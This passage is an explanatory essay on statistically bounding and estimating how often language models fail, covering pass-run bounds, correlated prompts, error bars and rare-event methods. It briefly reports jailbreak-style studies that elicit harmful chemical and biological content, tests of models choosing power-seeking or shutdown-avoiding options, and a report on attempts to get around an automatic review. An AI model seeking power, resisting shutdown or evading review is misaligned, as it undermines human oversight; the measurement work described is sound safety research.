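Yoon and colleagues tested Clotho on eight narrow tasks, such as correcting misspelt words and repairing broken JSON. With labels for 500 inputs per task, on average 5.4 percent of the total, Clotho scored a failing input higher than a passing one 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rankings from small open models also helped find failures in some commercial models whose internal states outsiders cannot read. For GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the 100 top-ranked inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in a random 100.

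Some results were worse than the average. On the JSON task, the top 500 in the ranking from one open model, Mistral 7B, contained only 7.9 failures of GPT-4o mini, compared with 14.9 in a random 500. All the models are now old, and newer ones would fail less often on such simple tasks.

Simpler methods may also provide part of the benefit. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a model's internal state before it writes code predicts whether the code will pass its tests, but that prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), simple features of a question predicted whether a model would answer it correctly about as well as internal states did. Yoon and colleagues compared Clotho with several statistical methods but not with simple features such as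 length, which a tester should try first.

Extending Clotho to open-ended requests would be difficult. Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with unambiguous answers and left out summaries and open questions, because Clotho requires some inputs to be labelled as passes or failures. For advice about the brother, someone would again have to decide which replies are good. The clusters are also specific to a task, and an open-ended model has no fixed list of tasks. When Yoon and colleagues viewed the spelling inputs in a space fitted to a different task, failures were much harder to tell from successes.

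A test set chosen in this way also can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. The top 100 inputs would suggest a failure rate of 42.5 percent, when the actual rate was 18.7 percent. This isn't a problem when the goal is to find failures, as long as nobody reports the higher figure as the model's actual failure rate.

### Empty classes and full ones

Testers can learn from an empty cell in the grid of attacks without having a hypothesis about the model. None of the six benchmarks includes an attack meant to disrupt a service, so no score on them is evidence of how a model would handle one. Coverage is most useful for finding gaps like this, where testers have no evidence and can add some.

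Full cells are harder to interpret. Suppose a model withstood 100 attacks in each of the 24 cells. This would show that the model is safe from every attack the grid describes only if every cell were uniform, and the typing errors and the families of near-identical questions are good reasons to doubt that they are. The next attack in any cell might therefore succeed. An attack that belongs in none of the cells would not lower the coverage figure. Choosing tests more cleverly cannot remove this doubt in general, because finding a finite test set guaranteed to expose every fault is undecidable.

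The 2,400 results could still support an estimate of the model's failure rate if the tester had drawn the attacks at random from a known population. The estimate's reliability would depend on that sampling, and reaching 100 percent coverage would not improve it.

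## What does a run of passed tests show about the failure rate?

A tester who can't test every possible input can still test a random sample. A random poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million, and the number of possible inputs matters just as little in testing. The 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens are therefore no obstacle, but the tester has to decide which distribution to draw from.

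To predict failures in real use, the natural choice is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs gave a systematic way to determine it in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). In a chatbot's profile, "thanks" might make up a large share of the traffic, the request about the brother's unpaid loan a tiny share, and most random strings of tokens almost none.

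The failure rate p is the probability that one input drawn from this profile leads to an unacceptable output. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that probability applies even to an ordinary program, which either fails on a given input or doesn't, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which of them trigger a fault. With a language model, the random choice of tokens adds further uncertainty, and p averages over both.

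A company that runs a chatbot can sample from its profile, even though nobody can write the full profile down. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers keep each conversation up to some point and replace the old model's next reply with one from the new model. The share of bad replies is a pre-release estimate of the new model's failure rate, which OpenAI can compare with real traffic after release.

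### Three thousand passes

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the profile and the model passes on all of them. If the failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

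p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for safety engineers. At 95 percent confidence, a bound of one failure in 100 requires 300 passes, and one in 10,000 requires 30,000.

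A run of 3,000 passes therefore puts an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If people then use the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the tester can't determine from the 3,000 passes which number is closer to the truth.

More generally, to show that a model will fail less than once on average in N uses, a tester has to bring the bound below 1/N, which takes about 3N passes. So the tester would have to test the model about three times as much as people will use it.

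OpenAI used the same arithmetic when it tested models on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It calculated that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003 percent (3 divided by 100,000) would have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled replies. A model judge graded the replies, so the calculation holds only if the judge detects the behaviour.

### Failing and trying again

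*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers what should happen after a failure during the test, using a real case. A utility company wanted to show that the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software. Meeting the target at 99 percent confidence requires 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure, and the plan was to run 5,000.

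If the software failed one of the tests, the engineers would have to fix the fault, and the regulator might then ask for the same run of tests again. Littlewood and Wright object that a system that repeats the run often enough will eventually pass it, even if nobody fixes anything. For example, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. In 14 attempts, it has a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 at least once.

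Their alternative counts the earlier failure as evidence. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must pass 5,635 further demands, more than the original test required. The number is 6,634 if the failure comes on the first demand, and 2,033 if it comes on the last demand of the original test.

Littlewood and Wright assume that repairing a fault doesn't introduce new ones. This is a strong assumption even for reactor software, and a much stronger one for a language model, because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change its replies to any other request. Tests the model passed before retraining are then weaker evidence of how it behaves afterwards. A developer who retrains after each failed test and reports only the final run without failures has weaker evidence than the 3/n bound implies.

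### A million years of testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this reasoning to aircraft controls in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure:

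| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/n rule, a tester who wanted 95 percent confidence would need three times as many hours, all without a failure.

Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from which researchers had removed faults one by one. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

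But the outlook changes completely for a system that rarely receives an input. The requirement applies to the whole ten-hour mission. At ten inputs per second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, while at one per hour it contains ten, so each can have a failure probability 36,000 times higher. The tester also doesn't have to wait an hour between inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure on one copy is:

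| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are probably too optimistic. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right, so a test often takes longer than the same computation in real use.

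### The aircraft and the chatbot

For a single user, a language model belongs near the bottom of that table. The user sends perhaps a few requests an hour, and a tester can run thousands of copies of the model at once without buying an aircraft computer for each. A large company can easily afford to generate three million replies, which is enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if all of them pass.

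Judging those replies takes much longer than generating them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, measured this imbalance on a small control algorithm with a formal specification as its oracle. A processor core could run about a million cases per second, but only 320 if it also checked the results. The imbalance is much worse with language models. If an expert needs five minutes per reply, judging three million replies takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A model judge is far faster, but when failures are this rare, its false alarms would greatly outnumber the real failures.

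The aircraft's problem also arises when a company counts failures across all of a chatbot's users. Suppose the chatbot answers 10 million requests a day, and the company wants at most one disastrous reply a year. The failure rate for such replies then has to be below one in 3.65 billion. Showing this by testing would take about 11 billion passes, or three years of the chatbot's traffic, with a reliable verdict on every reply. Testing can support a claim that an individual user will rarely get a bad answer, but showing that disasters will be this rare across all users would take an impractically large sample.

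### Even odds

Littlewood and Wright point out that 99 percent confidence in an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate is not enough to predict how likely the reactor software is to get through the next year. There is still a 1 percent chance that the rate is anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent, and treating it as 0.1 percent would be "dangerously misleading".

Bayesian statistics can give a prediction, but the tester has to start with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p was before the test. Suppose the tester knows very little and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n passes, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m inputs also pass is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over this distribution:

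∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵐ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is about one half. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument about running time in a 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and the tester knows little else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

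After 3,000 passes, the model has a 91 percent chance of passing all of the next 300 tests, a 50 percent chance of passing all of the next 3,000, and a 0.03 percent chance of getting through 10 million uses without a failure.

One can fairly object to the prior. Someone who treats all failure rates as equally plausible expects the model to fail half the time before seeing a single reply, and nobody expects that of a leading model on ordinary requests. A tester with better information can start from a more favourable belief, equivalent to having already seen b passes. The formula then becomes

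(n + b + 1)/(n + b + m + 1).

For a 90 percent chance of 10 million uses without failure, n + b has to be about 90 million. If the tester has run only 3,000 tests, nearly all of this has to come from b, so the tester must have been almost as confident before the tests as after them. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that, for aircraft and other systems with extreme requirements, a feasible amount of testing adds very little to what one already believed.

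The remaining confidence has to come from other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the design, mathematical proofs about parts of the program or experience with similar systems. Ladkin and Littlewood think critical software can rarely be assessed adequately by statistical testing alone or by knowledge of its internal workings alone. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that combining sources of evidence can justify a claim of higher reliability, but not high enough for the most extreme requirements.

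This approach is also hard to apply to language models. In their later survey, Littlewood and Strigini list novelty and complexity among the reasons software reliability is difficult to establish. Engineers learn less from earlier products when each differs greatly from the last, and they can't reason well about a system that no one person understands. Both problems apply fully to a newly trained model.

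### When the bound holds

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guide partly because some engineers wanted to "put in the numbers" and declare their software safe. In a typical case, a client has logs of about 100 million hours in which an operating system never failed, far more than the tables require. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the numbers mean nothing unless several conditions hold:

- The inputs in the test come from the same distribution as the inputs in future use.
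- The outcome of one test doesn't depend on the outcomes of others.
- The tester detects every failure.
- The failure rate stays constant, which requires that the system doesn't change.

They insist that the distributions be identical, not merely similar. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs activates a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. The logs may contain no example of this combination. If the new use occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, however long it has run without failure. A language model's users change what they ask for all the time, so the distributions match approximately at best, and only for a while.

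If an oracle misses failures at random, the bound weakens by a predictable amount. For example, if the oracle catches only half of all failures, the bound after n passes is 6/n instead of 3/n. But if the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible medical claim that only a specialist could fault, no number of passes can bound the rate of that kind of failure.

A system's behaviour can also change without anyone touching its code. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. With language models, the company that runs a model may change its numerical precision or the length of text it accepts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*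 (2026) that such changes can be hard to detect from overall scores, and advises evaluators to record which provider and settings they used.

The reactor test came unusually close to meeting all the conditions. The parties agreed that the simulator produced realistic emergencies and that they could judge each response correctly. Real emergencies were likely to be so far apart that one would not affect the next. Few tests of language models come as close. In particular, their prompts are often not independent, because writing thousands of unrelated prompts takes a lot of work.

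### Ten thousand prompts from a hundred templates

To save that work, a tester might write 100 templates and fill each with 100 different sets of names, amounts and places, which gives 10,000 prompts. One template could produce 100 versions of the request about the unpaid loan, with a brother, a cousin or a colleague as the borrower. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each further version adds less information than a new kind of request would.

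The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two independent ones also works for prompts. If each template produces m prompts, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is ρ, the effective number of independent prompts among N is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 480, independent prompts. If the model passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/480, or 0.6 percent, instead of 0.03 percent. Adding more versions of each template would barely help, because 100 templates can't be equivalent to more than 100/0.2, or 500, independent prompts.

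The tester also can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because all the outcomes are the same. The estimate has to come from a harder test, another model, or an assumption.

Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports results on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark containing many versions of each school mathematics problem with the details changed. For a small mathematics model, the correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04.

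Qiu then repeatedly drew samples of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much the score varied. Its standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. By the formula, the 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, which treat every problem as independent, were about the same width in both cases, but the share that contained the right score fell from 99 percent with 100 templates to 51 percent with ten.

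In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, found the same problem in widely used benchmarks. He recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only a tenth larger.

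Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, its intervals contained the right score 85 percent of the time with ten templates, and never when all the programming tasks came from one repository. For the mathematics problems, Qiu also estimated the correlation from separate questions and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. The widened intervals contained the right score 93 to 98 percent of the time.

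### New questions or repeated answers?

Because a language model's answers vary, a tester can also get more data by asking the same question again. This reduces only part of the uncertainty. Let B be the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W the average variance between repeated answers to one question. With n questions and K answers to each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

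(B + W/K) / n.

Asking each question more times shrinks W/K but does not change B. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which gives B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Asking 100 questions six times each produces 600 answers but is only as precise as asking 225 different questions once each.

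The same reasoning applies when a model passes every test. If it passes 1,000 prompts ten times each, the upper bound on its failure rate is between 0.03 and 0.3 percent. The lower figure holds if failures are equally likely on every prompt, because each answer is then an independent test. If a model that fails a prompt always fails it, the nine repeat answers add no information and the bound is 0.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions were mostly repeated failures on a few questions, which suggests that a careful tester should assume a bound near 0.3 percent.

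Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between answers. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a question that the model answered correctly 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40 percent question becomes one it always gets wrong. W drops to zero, but B triples to 1/4. The total is the same as with one answer per question at the normal temperature, and the tester can no longer reduce it by asking the same questions again. The test also measures the model at a setting that users may never encounter.

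Repeated answers show how consistent the model is. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a flexible curve to the success rates on different tasks. With five attempts per task, its estimates stayed close to reference results from 80 attempts.

### Error bars in practice

When Miller wrote in 2024, most published scores on question-and-answer tests had no error bars. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, calculate in advance how many questions they need, and check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free library that computes intervals from the results table that testing tools already produce. It also notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported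 gap between two models.

An error bar is meaningful only if the reader knows which quantity it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Because the questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy, its uncertainty comes only from variation between repeated answers. Generalized accuracy also has uncertainty from the choice of questions, so its intervals are wider.

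Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better at that kind of question. The report also shows how to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeats of the same question. In one comparison, a group of models scored about 83 percent on questions about small tables of data and about the same on questions about logical validity. NIST found that the models were more consistent on each table question but varied more from one table question to the next. More questions would be especially valuable for the tables, and more repeats would help more with the logic questions.

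Generalized accuracy is usually the more useful quantity, but it isn't the failure rate in real use, because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. A narrow interval for graduate-level chemistry questions doesn't show how often the model gives bad advice about family loans. Estimating that would require a sample of such requests from the operational profile.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one if both answer the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Hard questions lower both models' scores together, so using the same questions reduces the variance of the difference without any extra labels. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

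The usual error bars assume that the average score follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are usually far too small with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Bayesian and other methods that are just as easy to compute. The usual error bars are most misleading when a model gets a perfect score. If a model passes all 50 tests in a specialised benchmark, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. The exact calculation, with (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, still allows a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent.

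## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

A test run with no failures gives only an upper bound on a model's failure rate, but developers often have nothing better to report. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives a share of 0.0 percent for attempts to get around an automatic review. They point out that finding zero failures in a sample does not establish the failure rate.

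Measuring a low failure rate directly takes even more answers than bounding it. To measure a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent, a tester has to see around 100 failures, which takes about 10 million answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle to showing that a model succeeds 99.999 percent of the time.

### Near misses

When an ordinary program passes a test, the tester usually can't tell how close it came to failing. But a language model has a probability for every possible answer to a prompt, including the bad ones it didn't give. A tester who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of any particular answer, which takes only one run of the model over the text. Without that access, the tester can estimate the probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the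 answer appears.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. They found that this probability is small but not zero for many prompts, including attempted jailbreaks that the model nearly always refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 1,000 harmful requests, but the most dangerous prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a billion for the first model and 2 percent for the second. Their test records look the same, although the second model is much more likely to fail in later use.

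Small probabilities also add up. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, that is 63 percent, even though no single prompt is likely to cause trouble.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

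ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that among the highest scores, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. They convert this score back to a probability.

The exponent of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The method then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above about 0.2 percent (an exponent of 2.67), and one in 100,000 has one above about 1.7 percent (an exponent of 1.78).

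The main experiment was about misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract a piece of harmful information. Jones and colleagues then computed how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

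Over all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were minute, and confusing 10⁻¹² with 10⁻⁹ would rarely change a decision. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the ten worst prompts.

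Jones and colleagues also tried less artificial targets. They sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Some of the options involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

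### A bump in the tail

The forecast depends on the tail of the distribution being smooth, so that failures on the ten worst prompts in the test are milder versions of later failures. When the tail is smooth, the method usually overestimates risk. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that it can underestimate risk if a rare group of prompts fails for a different reason and the test contains none of them.

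Suppose one prompt in 30,000 uses an obscure trick that nearly always works. A test of 900 prompts has a 3 percent chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 has a 95 percent chance. The ten worst prompts in the test will almost certainly be ordinary ones, so even a line that fits their scores well can't reveal the trick.

Tails in real data aren't reliably smooth either. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores, including toxicity and the probability that a reply starts with a harmful word, on WildChat, the public collection of conversations that OpenAI also used. The tail's shape differed greatly between scores and changed with the size of the test.

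Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They tried this on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a program that moved through a grid while avoiding hazards. Both tests included a rare group of especially difficult inputs. Their first version often made models more predictable by making them worse on many inputs, so they blocked any change that would increase an input's risk. The forecasts then improved substantially, with little or no loss of performance on the main task. But the training used examples from the rare group, and a developer won't have examples of a trick that nobody has discovered.

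Even a perfect forecast gives only a typical score for the worst of n prompts, and a developer could easily mistake it for an upper limit. If exactly one prompt in n scores above the forecast level, a random sample of n prompts has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does.

### Six steps of one in ten

Another approach is to reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Give every sample a score s that rises as it gets closer to failure, and set thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K is the failure. With L₀ set low enough for every sample to pass,

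P(s ≥ L_K) = ∏ P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}).

If there are six stages and each has a probability of 0.1, the failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶.

The tester might start with 1,000 samples, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy these to get back to 1,000. A random procedure then alters the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy's score below the current threshold. The tester repeats this until the samples fail. Six stages take about 6,000 samples, plus the work of altering them. If the samples within each stage were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 23 percent. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples for the same precision.

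It is hard to make small random changes to a text that keep it plausible and still move it towards failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) avoids this problem by altering the model's internal activations instead. The method estimates how often a particular token becomes the model's top choice on random input. The score is that token's margin over the highest-ranked alternative, and it is negative until the token becomes the top choice.

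They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are far smaller than any commercial model. For each of eight kinds of random input, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Earlier researchers had measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

Methods that searched for real inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. The best earlier method that works on activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Across the estimators compared, the standard deviation of these errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so errors of a factor of four were common even at the low end. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method scored better because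 it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the older method.

Some of the altered activations may also not correspond to any text a user could type, so the estimate may include failures that can't happen. For this reason, Parulekar and Liu say that their method doesn't certify that a model is safe.

### Giving more attention to suspicious answers

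A weighted ensemble applies the idea of stages to answers the model is still writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the method from simulations of molecules. The model starts many answers to one prompt, all with equal weight. At intervals, the software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies answers in the small groups and drops some in the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

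For example, a tester might have 1,000 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.001 each, of which 990 look harmless and ten look suspicious. The software might continue 500 of each, copying the suspicious ones to reach that number. Each harmless answer then has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198, and each suspicious one 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious answers turn out toxic and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1 percent. Without copying, the tester would have expected one toxic answer.

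Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, though poor grouping can make it much noisier. In their main test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued the opening of a story, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. The reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. Grouping by the model's internal state early on and by toxicity later was about twice as efficient.

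Averaged over 40 runs, the best version's estimate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, within 1 percent of the reference. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the rate itself, so a single run shows little more than that toxic stories are very rare. The reference is also uncertain, since it comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million, so the close agreement was partly luck.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, the average estimates for three kinds of request differed from the reference rates by 14 to 26 percent. But those rates were between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, high enough for a tester to measure directly with ease.

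A tester can still use stages without seeing a model's internal state. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies them to prompts and answers together, moving towards increasingly severe behaviour.

### Making failures common

Importance sampling uses an altered model that fails often and then corrects for the alteration. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) is the altered model's, the original failure rate is

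P(failure) = E_q[(p(y)/q(y)) · 1(y is a failure)],

where the average is over answers from the altered model and 1(…) equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are failures, each of which the original is a thousand times less likely to give. Each failure then counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

Researchers have altered the model in several ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, push its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They can also let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer and the original finish it, which keeps the answer's probabilities under the two versions closer together. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate rates near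 one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead.

All of these methods have trouble when failures take several forms. If the altered model almost never produces one form, the estimate will usually leave it out. When that form occasionally does appear, a single answer with a very large weight can dominate the estimate.

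Reichherzer and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in October 2026 with Amplify, Locate, Estimate. They start with two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after it. For each possible next token u, they compute

log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α[log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the model after training, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Positive values go further in the wrong direction, exaggerating whatever the training removed.

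The next step is to choose α. Failures should be common enough to count, but the rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth eventually levels off. To look for the last stretch of steady growth, the method measures how far the altered model's answers have moved from those of the model before training, which doesn't require anyone to label answers.

At the chosen value, α*, the tester labels a batch of about 1,000 answers. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failing answers show how fast that rate is changing:

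d log P/dα = average of d log p_α(y)/dα over the failing answers y.

The tester then extrapolates along a straight line on a log scale back to the original model. In one example, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time it took, and a plain comparison counted as a failure. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If the slope were 1.5, going back 5.5 units to α = −1 would multiply the failure rate by e^(−8.25), giving an estimate of about 3 in 100,000. A 10 percent error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.3.

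The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, and failures in short pieces of code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Counting failures that rare can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers.

Importance sampling on the same batches worked well when a failure had only one form. On longer pieces of code, it was sometimes far off. For one target, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 31 percent too high. For another, the straight-line estimate was off by a factor of five, and importance sampling was 32 percent too high. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning, although it doesn't show which is more accurate.

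Pernice and Aranguri had earlier drawn a similar line in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* by labelling answers at several values of α. Both methods need the token probabilities of two related models, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial systems.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

All the methods so far estimate the rate of a failure that somebody has already described. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates what remains undiscovered, using a method ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. It applies the method to fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and security holes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the underlying formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

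If f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n tests, then

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

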